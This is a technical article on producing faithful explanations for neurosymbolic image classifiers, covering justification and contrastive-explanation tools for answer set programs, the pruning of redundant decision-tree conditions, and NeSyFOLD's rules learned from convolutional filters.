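For the same picture, the program now has two answer sets, one with `stable` and one with `unstable`. The well-founded model leaves both atoms undecided. To explain `stable`, xASP2 has to assume that `unstable` is false, and its graph marks that node as an assumption. The user can then see that the rules alone do not determine the label.

The s(CASP) tree would also show the problem, but less directly. Its reasons for finding no evidence for `unstable` would include "it is assumed that 'stable' holds", so the verdict would appear among its own grounds. The support graph from xclingo would be the same as before r4 was added, and a sentence based on it would sound just as certain.

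### What each tool can explain

The three tools also accept different kinds of rules. A *choice rule* lets the solver select atoms from a list, an *aggregate* counts or adds things up, and a *disjunction* gives alternatives in a rule's head. The survey reports the following support:

| | xclingo | s(CASP) | xASP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can explain absent atoms | no | yes | yes |
| Choice rules | yes | no | yes |
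| Aggregates | no | no | yes |
| Disjunction | yes | no | no |

A user who asks why a tower is *not* unstable therefore needs s(CASP) or xASP2. If the program contains a rule with an aggregate, such as "unstable if at least two blocks are displaced", only xASP2 will work. None of the three systems supports weak constraints, which rank a program's answer sets by penalties.

Explanation tools that support choice rules do not always give a useful reason. If a rule lets the solver pick either "duck" or "hen" for every bird, "duck" is in the answer set because the solver picked it, and according to the survey, there is no better explanation.

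A support graph can also exist for a set of atoms that is not an answer set, if the program contains disjunctions. Take the rules "duck or hen" and "duck or goose". The set {duck, hen} has a support graph in which the first rule gives `hen` and the second gives `duck`, but it is not an answer set, because `duck` alone satisfies both rules. In *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming*, Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) proved that the models with support graphs are the same as those of two other proposals for treating disjunction (one of them slightly relaxed), and that they always include all the answer sets. xclingo avoids the problem by starting from an answer set. In programs without disjunction, a model is an answer set exactly when it has an acyclic support graph.

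UCOREXPLAIN, another recent tool, looks for a contradiction instead. It adds a rule that makes the program inconsistent if the verdict holds, and lets the program's rules be switched on or off. It then searches for a preferred set of rules from which the contradiction follows in simple steps. It can also cite a rule whose head does not contain the atom being explained. For example, it could explain the absence of `unstable` by the constraint r3, because the tower is stable and r3 forbids having both verdicts at once.

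### Several justifications

A label can have more than one justification within a single answer set. Suppose the repaired program, without r4, also contains this rule:

```
(r5) stable ← wide_base, no_lean, not unstable
```

Both r1 and r5 now produce `stable`, and xclingo finds one explanation for each. An explanation that mentions only r1 describes one derivation correctly, but it suggests that the number of blocks matters. A third block would not change the label, since r5 would still apply. If the tower leaned, neither rule would apply and the program would give no label. The most useful short answer might therefore be that the tower does not lean, and that either its two blocks or its wide base is then enough to label it stable.

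Listing every justification quickly becomes impractical. Cabalar and Muñiz describe a row of *n* hills, each with a captain and two riflemen. When a captain signals, both riflemen fire, and either shot is enough to make the next captain signal. The program has one answer set with 3*n* + 1 atoms but 2ⁿ explanations, because each step can go through either rifleman. Ten hills give 31 atoms and 1,024 explanations.

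The survey mentions methods that find the shortest explanation or a chosen number of different ones. Shortness does not make an explanation more faithful, so the wording should at least be "one reason is" when other explanations exist.

### Several answer sets or none

When there are several answer sets, each has its own justifications. With r4 in the program, a tool can explain "stable" from one answer set and "unstable" from the other. s(CASP) also finds its own answer set during the search, so it could justify the right label with reasons from a different answer set than the one the classifier used.

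If the system accepts only labels that are in every answer set, the user needs to know why no answer set lacks the label. Adding the constraint `← stable`, which forbids the label, turns this into a question about inconsistency. The repaired program without r4 then has no answer set, which shows that every answer set must contain the label, so an explanation of the inconsistency also explains the label. With r4, the answer set containing `unstable` remains, so "stable" was not forced. The survey found no method that explains in one step why an atom appears in several particular answer sets.

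When a program has no answer set, debugging tools can look for a *minimal unsatisfiable set*, a group of rules that cannot all hold, but where removing any one makes the rest consistent. For the displaced tower under the original r1, the set consists of r1, r2, r3 and the facts `two_blocks`, `no_lean` and `displaced`, but not the wide base. A designer can use it to see that r1 has no exception for displaced blocks, or that one of the detectors may be wrong. DWASP works this way and is the only tool in the survey's comparison that supports disjunction, choice rules, weak constraints and aggregates.

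### Why this label and not that one

People who ask why a tower is stable often have another answer in mind. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why P and not Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the *foil*, is what the person expected. Eiter and two co-authors defined such explanations for answer set programs in 2023. Mallinger restated their definitions and built a prototype in *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs* (2025).

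The method looks for a changed program in which the foil (the label the user asks about instead) holds and the actual label does not. The user states which rules are fixed and which new facts the method may assume. The changed program must keep all the fixed rules and as many of the others as possible. The method must not assume the foil itself, because that would explain nothing.

To ask why the tower is stable and not unstable, we add a rule stating that the two detector results exclude each other:

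```
(r6) ← displaced, none_displaced
```

Suppose r1 (in its repaired form), r2, r3 and r6 are fixed, and `displaced` is the only permitted assumption. Only r2 can produce `unstable`, so the changed program must assume `displaced`. Because of r6, it must then drop `none_displaced`. All other rules and facts remain, and the new answer set contains `unstable` instead of `stable`.

The *counterfactual explanation* is a triple that compares the two programs:

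| Part | Tower example |
|---|---|
| A minimal set of rules that gives the actual verdict | r1, `two_blocks`, `no_lean` |
| A minimal set that gives the foil in the changed program | r2, `displaced` |
| Rules removed from the original program | `none_displaced` |

The method gets the contrastive explanation by deleting the triple's fixed rules and anything its first two parts share. This leaves {`two_blocks`, `no_lean`}, {`displaced`} and {`none_displaced`}. In words, the tower is stable because it has two blocks and does not lean, but it would have been unstable if a block had been displaced.

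The second half of that sentence is a better answer to the question than the first, because the tower in the changed program also has two blocks and no lean. These features do not distinguish the two cases, but they remain in the explanation because the method deletes only what both derivations use, and r2 uses neither feature.

The deletion helps more when the two derivations overlap. In an example Mallinger takes from the 2023 work, a classifier labels a bird as a crow, but the user expected a magpie. Both labels depend on the same rule for recognising a bird by its feathers, beak and shape. After the deletion, the explanation contains only dark wings for the crow and white wings for the magpie.

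The result depends strongly on which assumptions the user permits and which rules the user fixes. If `displaced` is not a permitted assumption, the question about the tower has no answer. If r6 is not fixed, the method can drop it and keep `none_displaced`, which gives a second explanation in which a block is both displaced and in place.

The question is about the picture when the rules are fixed, as in the tower example, and about the knowledge base when the facts are fixed. In the survey's donkey program, which is of the second kind, a 25-year-old donkey is sold and does not become a musician. The explanation is a constraint that bars donkeys over 21 from being musicians.

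Before solving, ordinary ASP software uses a *grounder*, which replaces variables with objects and usually discards rules that can never apply. In the original tower program, it could discard r2, because nothing in the program derives `displaced`. But the foil needs r2, so Mallinger wrote a simple grounder for the prototype that does not discard rules for this reason. This grounder does not support aggregates or functions.

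*Why this and not that?* (2025) describes another ASP implementation of contrastive explanations, with case studies on decision trees from three real-world datasets.

### Contrastive answers to questions about images

*A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to an ASP program that answers questions about CLEVR scenes. To find a contrastive explanation, the software changes the scene but keeps the rules and the question the same. It can add, remove or move an object, or change its colour, shape, size or material. Each change has a weight, and the explanation is the set of changes with the lowest total weight that produces the foil.

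In one example, the question is the size of the cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is to the left of a big sphere. The system answers "small", but the user expected "large". A full derivation would go from the sphere to the brown object and then to the cylinder. The contrastive explanation highlights only the cylinder and suggests changing its size.

In another scene, the question is whether the number of rubber objects left of the cube equals the number of metal cylinders. There is one of each, so the answer is "yes". To get "no", the software moves the cube 50 pixels to the left, past the only rubber object on that side. Judging by the printed coordinates, six pixels would have been enough, but the software moves objects in fixed steps. The explanation is minimal given the permitted changes and their costs, and different costs could favour changing an object's material instead.

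For 5,000 questions, the researchers computed explanations of why the system gave its answer rather than any other. Most answers flipped after one or two changes, and none needed more than five. Finding an explanation took 6.4 seconds on average, although one took 323 seconds. The researchers checked by eye that a sample of the explanations made intuitive sense, and left user studies for later.

These explanations can also help find errors. When the system gives a wrong answer, the researchers use the correct answer as the foil and look for the changes that would produce it. In their examples, these changes pointed to mistakes by the object detector. Such clues are useful, but the change with the lowest penalty may not match the real mistake. If the detector missed a brown cube, the program could correct the count by recolouring a grey cube, which may carry a lower penalty than adding an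 object.

The method can also flag answers that might be wrong. To do this, the researchers allow changes only to attributes with low confidence scores from the detector. If such a change could change the answer, a person should inspect the object. In one test scene, a blurred object had no effect on the answer, and the method gave no warning. In another, the blurred object could change the number of green cubes, so the method highlighted it.

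### Cost and scaling

Most of these tools run after the solver has finished, so they have to reconstruct reasoning that the solver did not record. The 2026 survey identifies this as a problem for programs that are large or hard to solve, because computing explanations has high complexity in general. It suggests building explanation methods into the solvers.

Grounding, which replaces variables with objects, adds to the computation time. Mallinger tested the prototype on the puzzle of placing *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another. Two of the puzzle's rules have four variables, and a rule with four variables has 31⁴, or 923,521, possible instances when there are 31 constants. With 4 queens, the grounded program had 78 rules and one explanation took 0.04 seconds. With 31 queens, it had 47,742 rules and an explanation took about 27 seconds. These times exclude grounding.

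The tower program has only a handful of rules, far below these sizes. Even the programs for questions about images have well under a hundred rules before grounding. However, several seconds per explanation would be too slow for a system that has to justify every label as it appears.

Explanations can also be too long, since a justification for a large program may involve many rules. The survey lists finding shorter, higher-level explanations as an open problem and notes that there are more explanation methods than working tools. Existing tools give either local or global explanations, so users have to choose and combine them according to their questions.

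## Reading a decision-tree branch and removing unneeded conditions

Justification tools for logic programs have to reconstruct which rules led to a label. This is easier with a decision tree, because each image follows exactly one branch, which contains every test the tree applied. Some of those tests may have made no difference to the label, and an explanation that includes them gives the reader false reasons along with the true ones.

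### From branch to sentence

Riley and Sridharan show part of the decision tree that classifies towers when their rules cannot. One highlighted branch has three conditions: the tower has fewer than three blocks, no significant lean, and a base that is not narrow. The branch ends at a leaf labeled "stable" with the figure 94%.

To turn a branch into a sentence, software collects the conditions, combines those about the same feature, and puts the result into a template. If a branch tests for fewer than five blocks and later for fewer than three, the sentence needs only "fewer than three". The highlighted branch becomes "this structure is stable because it has fewer than three blocks, does not lean and does not have a narrow base".

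The sentence should give the tree's conditions rather than the picture's values. "Because it has two blocks" is true of a two-block tower, but it suggests that a single block might have led to a different label. Izza and colleagues make the same point with a tree that predicts reoffending. For a 20-year-old, "aged 25 or under" is more informative than "aged 20" because it shows how far the age could change without affecting the prediction.

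### What the 94% refers to

The 94% is a share of the training examples that the rules could not classify, and such a sample can be unusual. If the program had only the two printed tower rules, for example, it would already label ordinary two-block towers without a lean as stable. The leaf could then contain only single blocks and two-block towers with a displaced block, for which the rules contradict each other. The printed tree may come from a run with other rules, but in any run, changing the rules can change the 94% even if the towers stay the same.

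The leaf shows a proportion but no count, so about 94% could mean 15 out of 16 examples or 470 out of 500. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying proportion runs from about 72% to 99% in the first case and from about 92% to 96% in the second.

Every tower at the leaf also gets the same figure, whether its blocks are neatly stacked or barely balanced, because the branch tests only three conditions. The figure does not account for detector errors either. If the network for lean misread the picture, the tower belongs at another leaf with a different proportion. An accurate second sentence would be "of the training examples that the rules could not classify and that met these three conditions, 94% were stable".

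### An answer that did not come from the branch

In a second worked example from the same paper, a user asks what a traffic sign means and the system replies "uneven surfaces ahead". When asked to explain, the system lists the features its networks detected. The sign is a white triangle with a red border and a bumpy-road symbol, and it has no secondary symbol, background image or cross.

The rules could not classify the sign, so the tree assigned the label from the colours alone. It did not use the bumpy-road symbol, which looks like the obvious reason for the label. Riley and Sridharan concede that colour is normally not enough to identify a sign, but point out that this tree only handles signs the rules cannot classify.

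A sentence taken from the branch would be "uneven surfaces, because the sign is white with a red border". It is less convincing than the list of features, but it is faithful. It also exposes a weakness, because the yield sign in the group's 2018 example has the same colours and this branch would give it the same label if no rule had classified it first.

A recurrent network produced the reply to the user from the tree's label, the full list of features and the question, not from the branch. It chose one of about 50 types of answer. Because the network's inputs include the symbol, its reply can include the symbol as a reason for a label that the tree based on colour.

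In their 2020 summary, Riley and Sridharan say instead that the tree answers questions about the classification and the recurrent network answers questions about the scene. The worked example does not fit this description, because its question about a sign's message is a question about the sign's class. A designer who wants faithful reasons can fill the template directly from the branch.

### Conditions that make no difference

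Riley and Sridharan also print two rules that come from branches of a tower tree:

```
¬stable(S) ← num_blocks(S,3), base(S,wide), struc_type(S,lean)
¬stable(S) ← num_blocks(S,3), base(S,narrow), struc_type(S,lean)
```

A leaning tower of three blocks is unstable whether its base is wide or narrow. The explanation "Unstable, because it has three blocks, a wide base and a lean" lists the tests correctly but wrongly suggests that the wide base contributed.

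The test of the base may still be useful elsewhere in the tree. Both leaves contain only unstable towers, so a split on the base directly above them would have brought no gain, and the learning program would not have made it. The base test must therefore come earlier, where it helps to sort other towers. This made-up tree for towers of at most three blocks shows how that can happen:

```
three blocks?
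├── no:  stable
└── yes: wide base?
    ├── yes: leans?
    │   ├── yes: unstable
    │   └── no:  stable
    └── no:  leans?
        ├── yes: unstable
        └── no:  block displaced?
            ├── yes: unstable
            └── no:  stable
```

The base matters for towers that do not lean, but a leaning tower has to pass the same test on its way down.

### Testing one feature at a time

Izza and colleagues give a general method for finding such conditions. It treats some features as *free*, which means that they may take any value:

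1. Free every feature that the branch does not test.
2. Free one feature that the branch does test.
3. Go down the tree from the root. At a test of a free feature, follow every line. At any other test, follow only the lines that agree with the branch.
4. If this leads to a leaf of another class, the feature has to stay in the explanation, so fix it again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature of the branch.

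The branch "three blocks, narrow base, leans" in the made-up tree ends in "unstable". If the base is left free, a leaning tower still reaches "unstable" on either side of the base test, so the base condition can be removed. The other two conditions must stay, because freeing either the lean or the number of blocks makes a "stable" leaf reachable. The remaining explanation is "unstable, because it has three blocks and leans".

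The branch "three blocks, narrow base, no lean, displaced block" also has an unneeded condition. If the lean is left unspecified, the only additional leaf that can be reached is also "unstable", so "no lean" can be removed, while the other three conditions stay. The full branch would have given the explanation "unstable, because it has three blocks and a narrow base, does not lean, and has a displaced block". A reader could conclude from this that the tower would be safer if it leaned.

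The conditions left after the last step form a *sufficient condition set*, which formal papers call an abductive explanation. They fix the class whatever values the other features take, and none of them can be dropped. Removing each feature needs to be tried only once, because freeing more features can only make more leaves reachable, so a feature that had to stay at one step would also have to stay later. The running time grows at most with the number of nodes multiplied by the number of features.

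*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses the same procedure and also applies it to a leaf without any picture. In that case, the result is a general statement, such as "every leaning tower of three blocks gets the label 'unstable'".

### From five conditions to two

A published tree for the game of noughts and crosses shows how much a branch can shrink. The learning program OSDT, which searches for accurate trees with few leaves, produced it from a collection of board positions. Izza and colleagues call the two classes 0 and 1:

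```
X in centre?
├── yes: 1
└── no:  X top left?
    ├── yes: X bottom left?
    │   ├── yes: 1
    │   └── no:  X top right?
    │       ├── yes: 1
    │       └── no:  0
    └── no:  X bottom right?
        ├── yes: X bottom left?
        │   ├── yes: 1
        │   └── no:  X top right?
        │       ├── yes: 1
        │       └── no:  0
        └── no:  0
```

Suppose a board has an X at bottom right and top right, but not in the centre, at top left or at bottom left. Its branch tests all five squares and ends in class 1. Going through the squares in the order of the branch gives:

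| Square freed | Can the board now reach class 0? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| centre | no | drop |
| top left | no | drop |
| bottom right | yes | keep |
| bottom left | no | drop |
| top right | yes | keep |

An X at bottom right and an X at top right are enough for the tree to give class 1, because it does so for all eight combinations of the other three squares. These two conditions guarantee only the tree's label. The tree is 83% accurate, so that label can be wrong.

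### How the order changes the result

For a board with an X in all four corners but not in the centre, the branch tests only the centre, top left and bottom left, and the method reduces these to top left and bottom left. Software can also start from all five squares, since the picture has a value for each, but then the result depends on the order in which it tries to drop them. Trying the centre, top left, bottom right, bottom left and top right, in that order, leaves bottom right and top right. The reverse order leaves top left and bottom left.

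Izza and colleagues name these two pairs. The tree also allows two more pairs, the top corners and the bottom corners. Izza and colleagues prefer to start from the branch, because the branch tests neither square in the pair on the right, so that pair does little to explain why boards on this branch get class 1.

The order in which the software frees conditions can also affect the length of the explanation. Suppose a tree labels a sign as a warning if it has an exclamation mark, or if it is a triangle with a red border, and a picture shows all three features. If the software frees the exclamation mark first, it has to keep both the triangle and the border, whereas freeing those two first leaves only the exclamation mark. *ExplAIner* (2026) uses larger trees with two such explanations to prove that FOIL, a logic for asking questions about classifiers, cannot express which explanation is the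 smallest.

A single branch can still yield several explanations. In one tree that Izza and colleagues tested, a branch of ten tests had 39 sufficient condition sets, with two to four features each. Finding a smallest set is NP-hard, but finding one that cannot be shortened further is fast. A designer should at least fix the order in which features are tried for removal, so that the same picture always gets the same explanation. One sensible choice is to start with the features whose detectors are least reliable, since the explanation then tends to depend on the better ones.

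### Redundancy in the best possible trees

A better learning program cannot always avoid unneeded conditions. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function that is true if at least one of *m* yes-or-no features is true:

f(x₁, …, xₘ) = x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ

An inspection system that labels a product "faulty" if a photograph shows any of *m* defects would compute this function. Whichever defect its tree tests first, a "yes" leads to a "faulty" leaf, and a "no" leaves the same problem with one fewer defect. The tree must therefore be a chain of *m* tests, with *m* leaves for "faulty" and one for "sound".

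The last "faulty" leaf lies at the end of a branch with *m* conditions, where the first *m* − 1 defects are absent and the last one is present. That defect alone is enough for the label, so with 20 possible defects, the full branch contains 19 irrelevant absences and one reason. Changing the order of the tests only changes which defect comes last. Every tree that computes the function without pointless tests has this shape, including the smallest.

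Izza and colleagues also describe the trees that have no redundancy, in which every condition on every branch is necessary for that branch's class. They argue that learning programs are very unlikely to produce such trees in practice, because few functions allow them.

### How often it happens

To measure redundancy in practice, the same authors built trees from 67 public datasets with two learning programs. IAI is a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. ITI, an older program, produced deeper trees on average.

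| Average over the trees | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Branches with at least one unneeded feature | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a branch | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to remove the redundancy from a whole tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

The results varied widely. In some trees, more than 85% of branches were redundant, and in one ITI tree these branches covered 98% of possible inputs. The percentages of possible inputs give every combination of feature values equal weight, however rare, so they do not measure how many real cases would get an overlong explanation.

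The two datasets closest to image classification are for recognizing letters and handwritten digits. Only 1% and 0% of branches in their IAI trees had redundancy, likely because there are many classes. With 26 letters, letting a feature take any value will usually make a leaf for another letter reachable, so the condition on that feature is needed. A classifier with many classes may therefore have less redundancy than one that only separates stable towers from unstable ones.

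The most extreme reductions were in deep trees. In a tree for thyroid data, a branch of length 40 shrank to five or six features. Some of that reduction may come from merging repeated tests, since ITI often tests the same feature several times on one branch.

Trees from programs that search for the best small tree were no less redundant. In four examples from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of branches were redundant. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, all with at least one redundant branch. They say "most" published examples have redundancy, so the list may leave out trees without it.

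### What would have to change

Branches that end in another class also provide contrastive explanations. For each one, the software records the set of picture features that conflict with the branch's conditions. It then discards any set that contains a smaller set from another branch. Izza and colleagues point out that this gives at most one explanation per branch, so software can quickly list them all. For logic programs, finding contrastive explanations required a search through changed programs.

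In the made-up tree, three branches end in "stable", and each conflicts with one feature of the tower with three blocks, a narrow base, no lean and a displaced block. The tree would have labelled this tower stable if it had fewer blocks, a wide base, or every block in place. This describes only how the tree classifies towers, and a wider base might not keep a real tower with a displaced block standing. If the user has a particular class in mind, the software only needs to consider the branches that end in that class.

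A sufficient condition set must block every branch to another class, so it contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. For the board with four filled corners, reaching class 0 requires removing either the top-left and bottom-right Xs or the bottom-left and top-right Xs. Choosing one square from each pair gives the four sufficient pairs mentioned above.

Izza and colleagues also define contrastive explanations for a whole branch, which leave out features that the branch does not test. These can be false for an individual picture. For the four-corner board's branch, one such explanation is the top-left square alone. But removing the top-left X from this board leaves the class at 1, because the bottom two corners are still filled. The class changes only if the bottom-right X is removed too. A sentence about one picture should therefore be based on all of the picture's features.

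### Combinations that cannot occur

The test treats every combination of feature values as possible, even impossible ones. Suppose a tree first checks for a displaced block and labels the tower "unstable" if it finds one. Otherwise, it checks for a single block and labels that "stable". For a single block, the method would keep both "no displaced block" and "single block", because without the first condition the tree could reach the "unstable" label. But a single block has no block below it to be displaced from, so "it is a single block" should be enough.

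An explanation that ignores such limits may be longer than necessary, but it is still sufficient, since ruling out combinations can only remove counterexamples. One of the methods by Izza and colleagues translates the tree into a logical formula, to which users can add constraints on the features. Constraints of the form "if these hold, then that holds" or "these cannot all hold together" do not make the problem fundamentally harder.

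For image classifiers, it is not obvious which combinations to exclude. Separate networks detect the number of blocks and their displacement, so they can output a displaced single block even though no such tower exists, and the tree would then classify it as "unstable". If a constraint excludes this combination, the short explanation is correct for all real towers whose features are detected correctly. The longer explanation doesn't need the constraint and is correct for everything the detectors might output, which makes it better for finding errors in the system.

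### The case for the full branch

Decision trees have long been considered easy to interpret. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) cites Leo Breiman's 2001 verdict that on interpretability, "trees rate an A+". One argument for keeping the full branch is that it shows how the tree computed its answer, which a shortened version does not. The full branch is also easier to check. A reader can follow it down the tree in one pass, but confirming that a shortened explanation is sufficient requires looking at every leaf still reachable under the remaining conditions.

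The problem is that the route is specific to one tree. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) point out that many trees can give the same class for every input while evaluating it differently. They call such trees predictively equivalent and note that most learning programs return one of them arbitrarily. If the made-up tower tree tested the lean before the base, every tower would keep its label, but the branch for a leaning tower of three blocks would no longer mention the base. "Three blocks and a lean" would be a correct explanation for both trees.

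*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* explains that software can check in polynomial time whether two trees are equivalent. The software only needs to look for two branches, one from each tree, that have different classes but compatible conditions. Any input that follows both branches is a counterexample.

The difference matters when a feature is missing. If a hand covers the base of a leaning three-block tower, the made-up tree can't complete its second test, even though both possible answers lead to "unstable". McTavish and colleagues represent the tree as a logical formula that does not depend on the order of the tests, and find that trees in this form can handle missing values surprisingly well. The full branch shows which tests the tree applied, which helps when someone is looking for a faulty detector, but the shortened version better explains why the picture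 got its class.

### Turning branches into rules

The system takes its learned rules from branches whose examples all belong to one class, so the branch ending at the leaf with 94% stable towers cannot become a rule. It has to stay in the fallback tree, but it can still explain a label.

Riley and Sridharan used between 100 and 2,000 training examples for towers, so their suggested threshold of 10% would require between 10 and 200 examples at the leaf. Ten towers that are all unstable are weak evidence, since this would happen about 5% of the time even if 26% of such towers were stable. With 200 towers, it would happen about 5% of the time if 1.5% were stable. They presumably set a lower threshold for signs. Each of the 62 types of sign has 1.6% of the pictures on average, so few leaves with a single type could reach 10%.

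The next step is generalisation, which reduces the two rules about leaning towers to one:

```
¬stable(S) ← num_blocks(S,3), struc_type(S,lean)
```

At this point, the system compares only candidate and existing rules, whereas the method of Izza and colleagues checks every reachable leaf, including those with few or mixed examples. Two matching rules cover both values of a two-valued feature, such as the width of the base, but safely dropping a condition on a sign's main symbol would require evidence about all 39 possible values.

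The later test runs the whole program, with the candidate rule added, on training pictures. It can reveal errors that the tree could not, because the tree never received the pictures that the old rules classified correctly, and the new rule may apply to some of them. Because the test uses only training pictures, passing it does not show how the rule will perform on new ones. A final check removes rules that are special cases of others.

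The 30 trials of learned rules used a program from which the researchers had removed rules as the baseline. The improvement therefore shows that learned rules can make up for gaps, but not that they would improve a complete knowledge base. The learned rules also help with explanations, because the logic program can now classify pictures that previously went to the tree and the recurrent network, and a justification tool can trace their labels.

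The conditions of a branch always fix the class in a tree, but they may no longer do so when the branch becomes a rule in a knowledge base, where several rules can apply to the same picture. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) proves that a rule's conditions are sufficient if no rule for another class can apply at the same time. If none of the conditions is also redundant, they form a sufficient condition set, which a person can read directly from the rule. Without these properties, finding such a set can be computationally hard.

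Generalisation makes overlaps more likely, because a rule with fewer conditions applies to more pictures. The two published rules that give conflicting results for leaning towers on a wide base overlap in this way.

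## Rules learned from inside an image network

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) takes its features from inside an ordinary convolutional network trained only on class labels. In the systems described so far, a designer chose the named features and someone trained a detector for each. NeSyFOLD keeps the network up to its last convolutional layer and replaces everything above it with a learned logic program. The program is stratified and has a single atom in each rule head, so every picture leads to exactly one answer set.

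### From filter responses to zeros and ones

A *filter* is a small grid of weights that the network slides across its input. The filter produces a number at each position, and these numbers form a *feature map*, with high values where the input matches the pattern the filter has learned. The experiments used VGG16, a network whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters and so produces 512 maps for each picture.

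NeSyFOLD reduces each map to a single bit. For picture *i* and filter *k*, it first takes the norm of the map A, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

a(i,k) = ‖A(i,k)‖₂

It then sets a threshold for each filter from the mean and standard deviation of these norms over all training pictures:

θ(k) = α · mean(k) + γ · sd(k)

The filter counts as active (1) if a(i,k) is greater than θ(k), and inactive (0) otherwise. Padalkar and colleagues set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.7.

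Suppose a filter's norms have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The threshold is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8, which is below the mean. If the norms follow a normal distribution, the filter is active on about 62% of the pictures. Norms of 8.9 and 30 both become 1, while 8.7 becomes 0. The rules therefore leave out how strongly a filter responded, which the original network used.

### Learning rules with exceptions

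The result is a table with one row per training picture and one column per filter. FOLD-SE-M, a learning program by Wang and Gupta, turns this table into rules. It looks for conditions that cover many pictures of a class and few others, then learns exceptions for the pictures a rule wrongly covers.

Take a made-up set of 400 kitchens and 800 other rooms. A filter for cabinets is active on 300 of the kitchens and on 120 bathrooms. A setting called *ratio* limits the number of wrongly covered pictures per correctly covered one. Here it is 120/300 = 0.4, so with a limit of 0.5 the program accepts the condition. It then swaps the roles and looks for conditions that cover the 120 bathrooms but not the 300 kitchens. If a filter for toilets is active on 100 of these bathrooms and 10 of these kitchens, the result is:

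```
kitchen ← cabinet, not ab1
ab1 ← toilet
```

The atom `ab1` stands for "abnormal". The rule now covers 290 kitchens and 20 bathrooms, and the program can then learn exceptions to the exception. A second setting, *tail*, is the minimum number of pictures a rule must cover, which keeps the program from writing rules for a handful of odd cases.

The finished rules form a *decision list*. The classifier tries them from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies.

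### Naming the filters

At first, the rules contain only filter numbers. To name the filters, NeSyFOLD uses ADE20k, a collection of pictures in which people have marked which object each pixel belongs to. For each filter in the rules, it takes the ten pictures with the highest norms, enlarges their feature maps to picture size, and uses the maps to mask everything the filter did not respond to. It then calculates how much of the remaining area each kind of object fills, adds up these scores over the ten pictures, and scales the totals.

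A filter's name includes the object with the highest score and any others whose scores are within a set margin of it. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name `cabinets1_door1`. The numbers in the name distinguish this filter from others named after the same objects.

Padalkar and colleagues call the score "intersection over union", but their formula divides by the highlighted area alone. A filter that finds taps but also highlights the surrounding wall could therefore be named "wall". The double names reflect a more general difficulty. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a layer often represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

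A filter's name also comes from its ten strongest responses, while the rules treat all responses above the threshold alike. The filter in the threshold example would get its name from ten pictures but count as active on more than half of the collection. A separate test is needed to check whether the name fits the other pictures.

If the names do fit, people can use them to write new rules. In a 2023 workshop paper with the same main title, *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta trained a network on pictures of deserts, highways and lakes. They then wrote a rule by hand that labels a picture "beach" if the filters for sand and water are both active. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach pictures, though the network had not been trained on that class. They tested it only on beach pictures, so the result does not show how often it would mislabel lake shores as beaches.

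### A published rule set

The workshop paper prints a rule set for three kinds of road scene. Without the variable for the picture, it reads:

```
(1) forest_road ← trees2, not house4, not ab1
(2) driveway    ← house5_building2
(3) desert_road ← not trees1, not ab2
(4) forest_road ← not house2, not trees2, trees3
(5) driveway    ← not house5_building2, not road2
(6) forest_road ← not road2

ab1 ← not trees3, house3_building1
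ab2 ← not ground1_road1, house1
```

These eight rules use ten filters and classify 83% of the test pictures correctly.

The paper also includes a justification for labelling one picture "forest road", produced by s(CASP), the tool that works backwards from a query. The label follows because `trees2` holds, there is no evidence for `house4`, and there is no evidence for `ab1` because `trees3` holds. Rule 1 comes first in the list, so these three filter values fix the label whatever the values of the other seven filters. None of the three can be dropped, so they are also a sufficient condition set.

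The paper translates rule 1 to mean that a forest road has "trees and no houses or buildings", which is stricter than the rule. Five filters have "house" in their names, but for this picture the rule depends only on house4. The other four could all be active and the label would still be "forest road". An accurate sentence would be "forest road, because the filters trees2 and trees3 responded and house4 did not".

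If they were active, rule 2 would apply as well. As an ordinary logic program, the rules would then have an answer set containing both `forest_road` and `driveway`, and only their order makes "forest road" the label. s(CASP) tries the rules from the top, so if a user asks which class the picture has, the first answer matches the decision list. But if the user asks why the picture is a driveway, s(CASP) will find a valid derivation of that label, even though the classifier did not give it. Software should therefore request a justification only for the label that the decision list produced.

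The order also matters for explanations based on lower rules. A picture gets "driveway" from rule 2 only if rule 1 did not apply, but a justification of `driveway` from rule 2 includes only `house5_building2`. A picture in which that filter is active can still be labelled "forest road", so a complete explanation would also include the reason rule 1 did not apply.

Rule 6 can never apply. A picture reaches it only if rules 2 and 5 have failed. If rule 2 failed, `house5_building2` is inactive, so rule 5 can fail only if `road2` is active. But rule 6 requires `road2` to be inactive. Padalkar and colleagues describe rule 6 as one for unusual forest roads. That is a natural reading of the line on its own, but it would mislead a reader about the classifier, which never uses the rule.

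### Accuracy and fidelity

Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC, a 2021 system by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi. ERIC also turns filter responses into bits, but it learns its rules with an algorithm similar to those for decision trees, and people have to name its filters by hand. ERIC's code is proprietary, so its figures come from its developers' papers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with fidelity to the network in brackets. The last column is for networks given extra training that makes their filters respond to fewer classes.

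| Pictures | Classes | Network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 97 | 89 (89) | 92 (93) | 92 (93) |
| The same and kitchen | 3 | 94 | 81 (82) | 84 (85) | 86 (87) |
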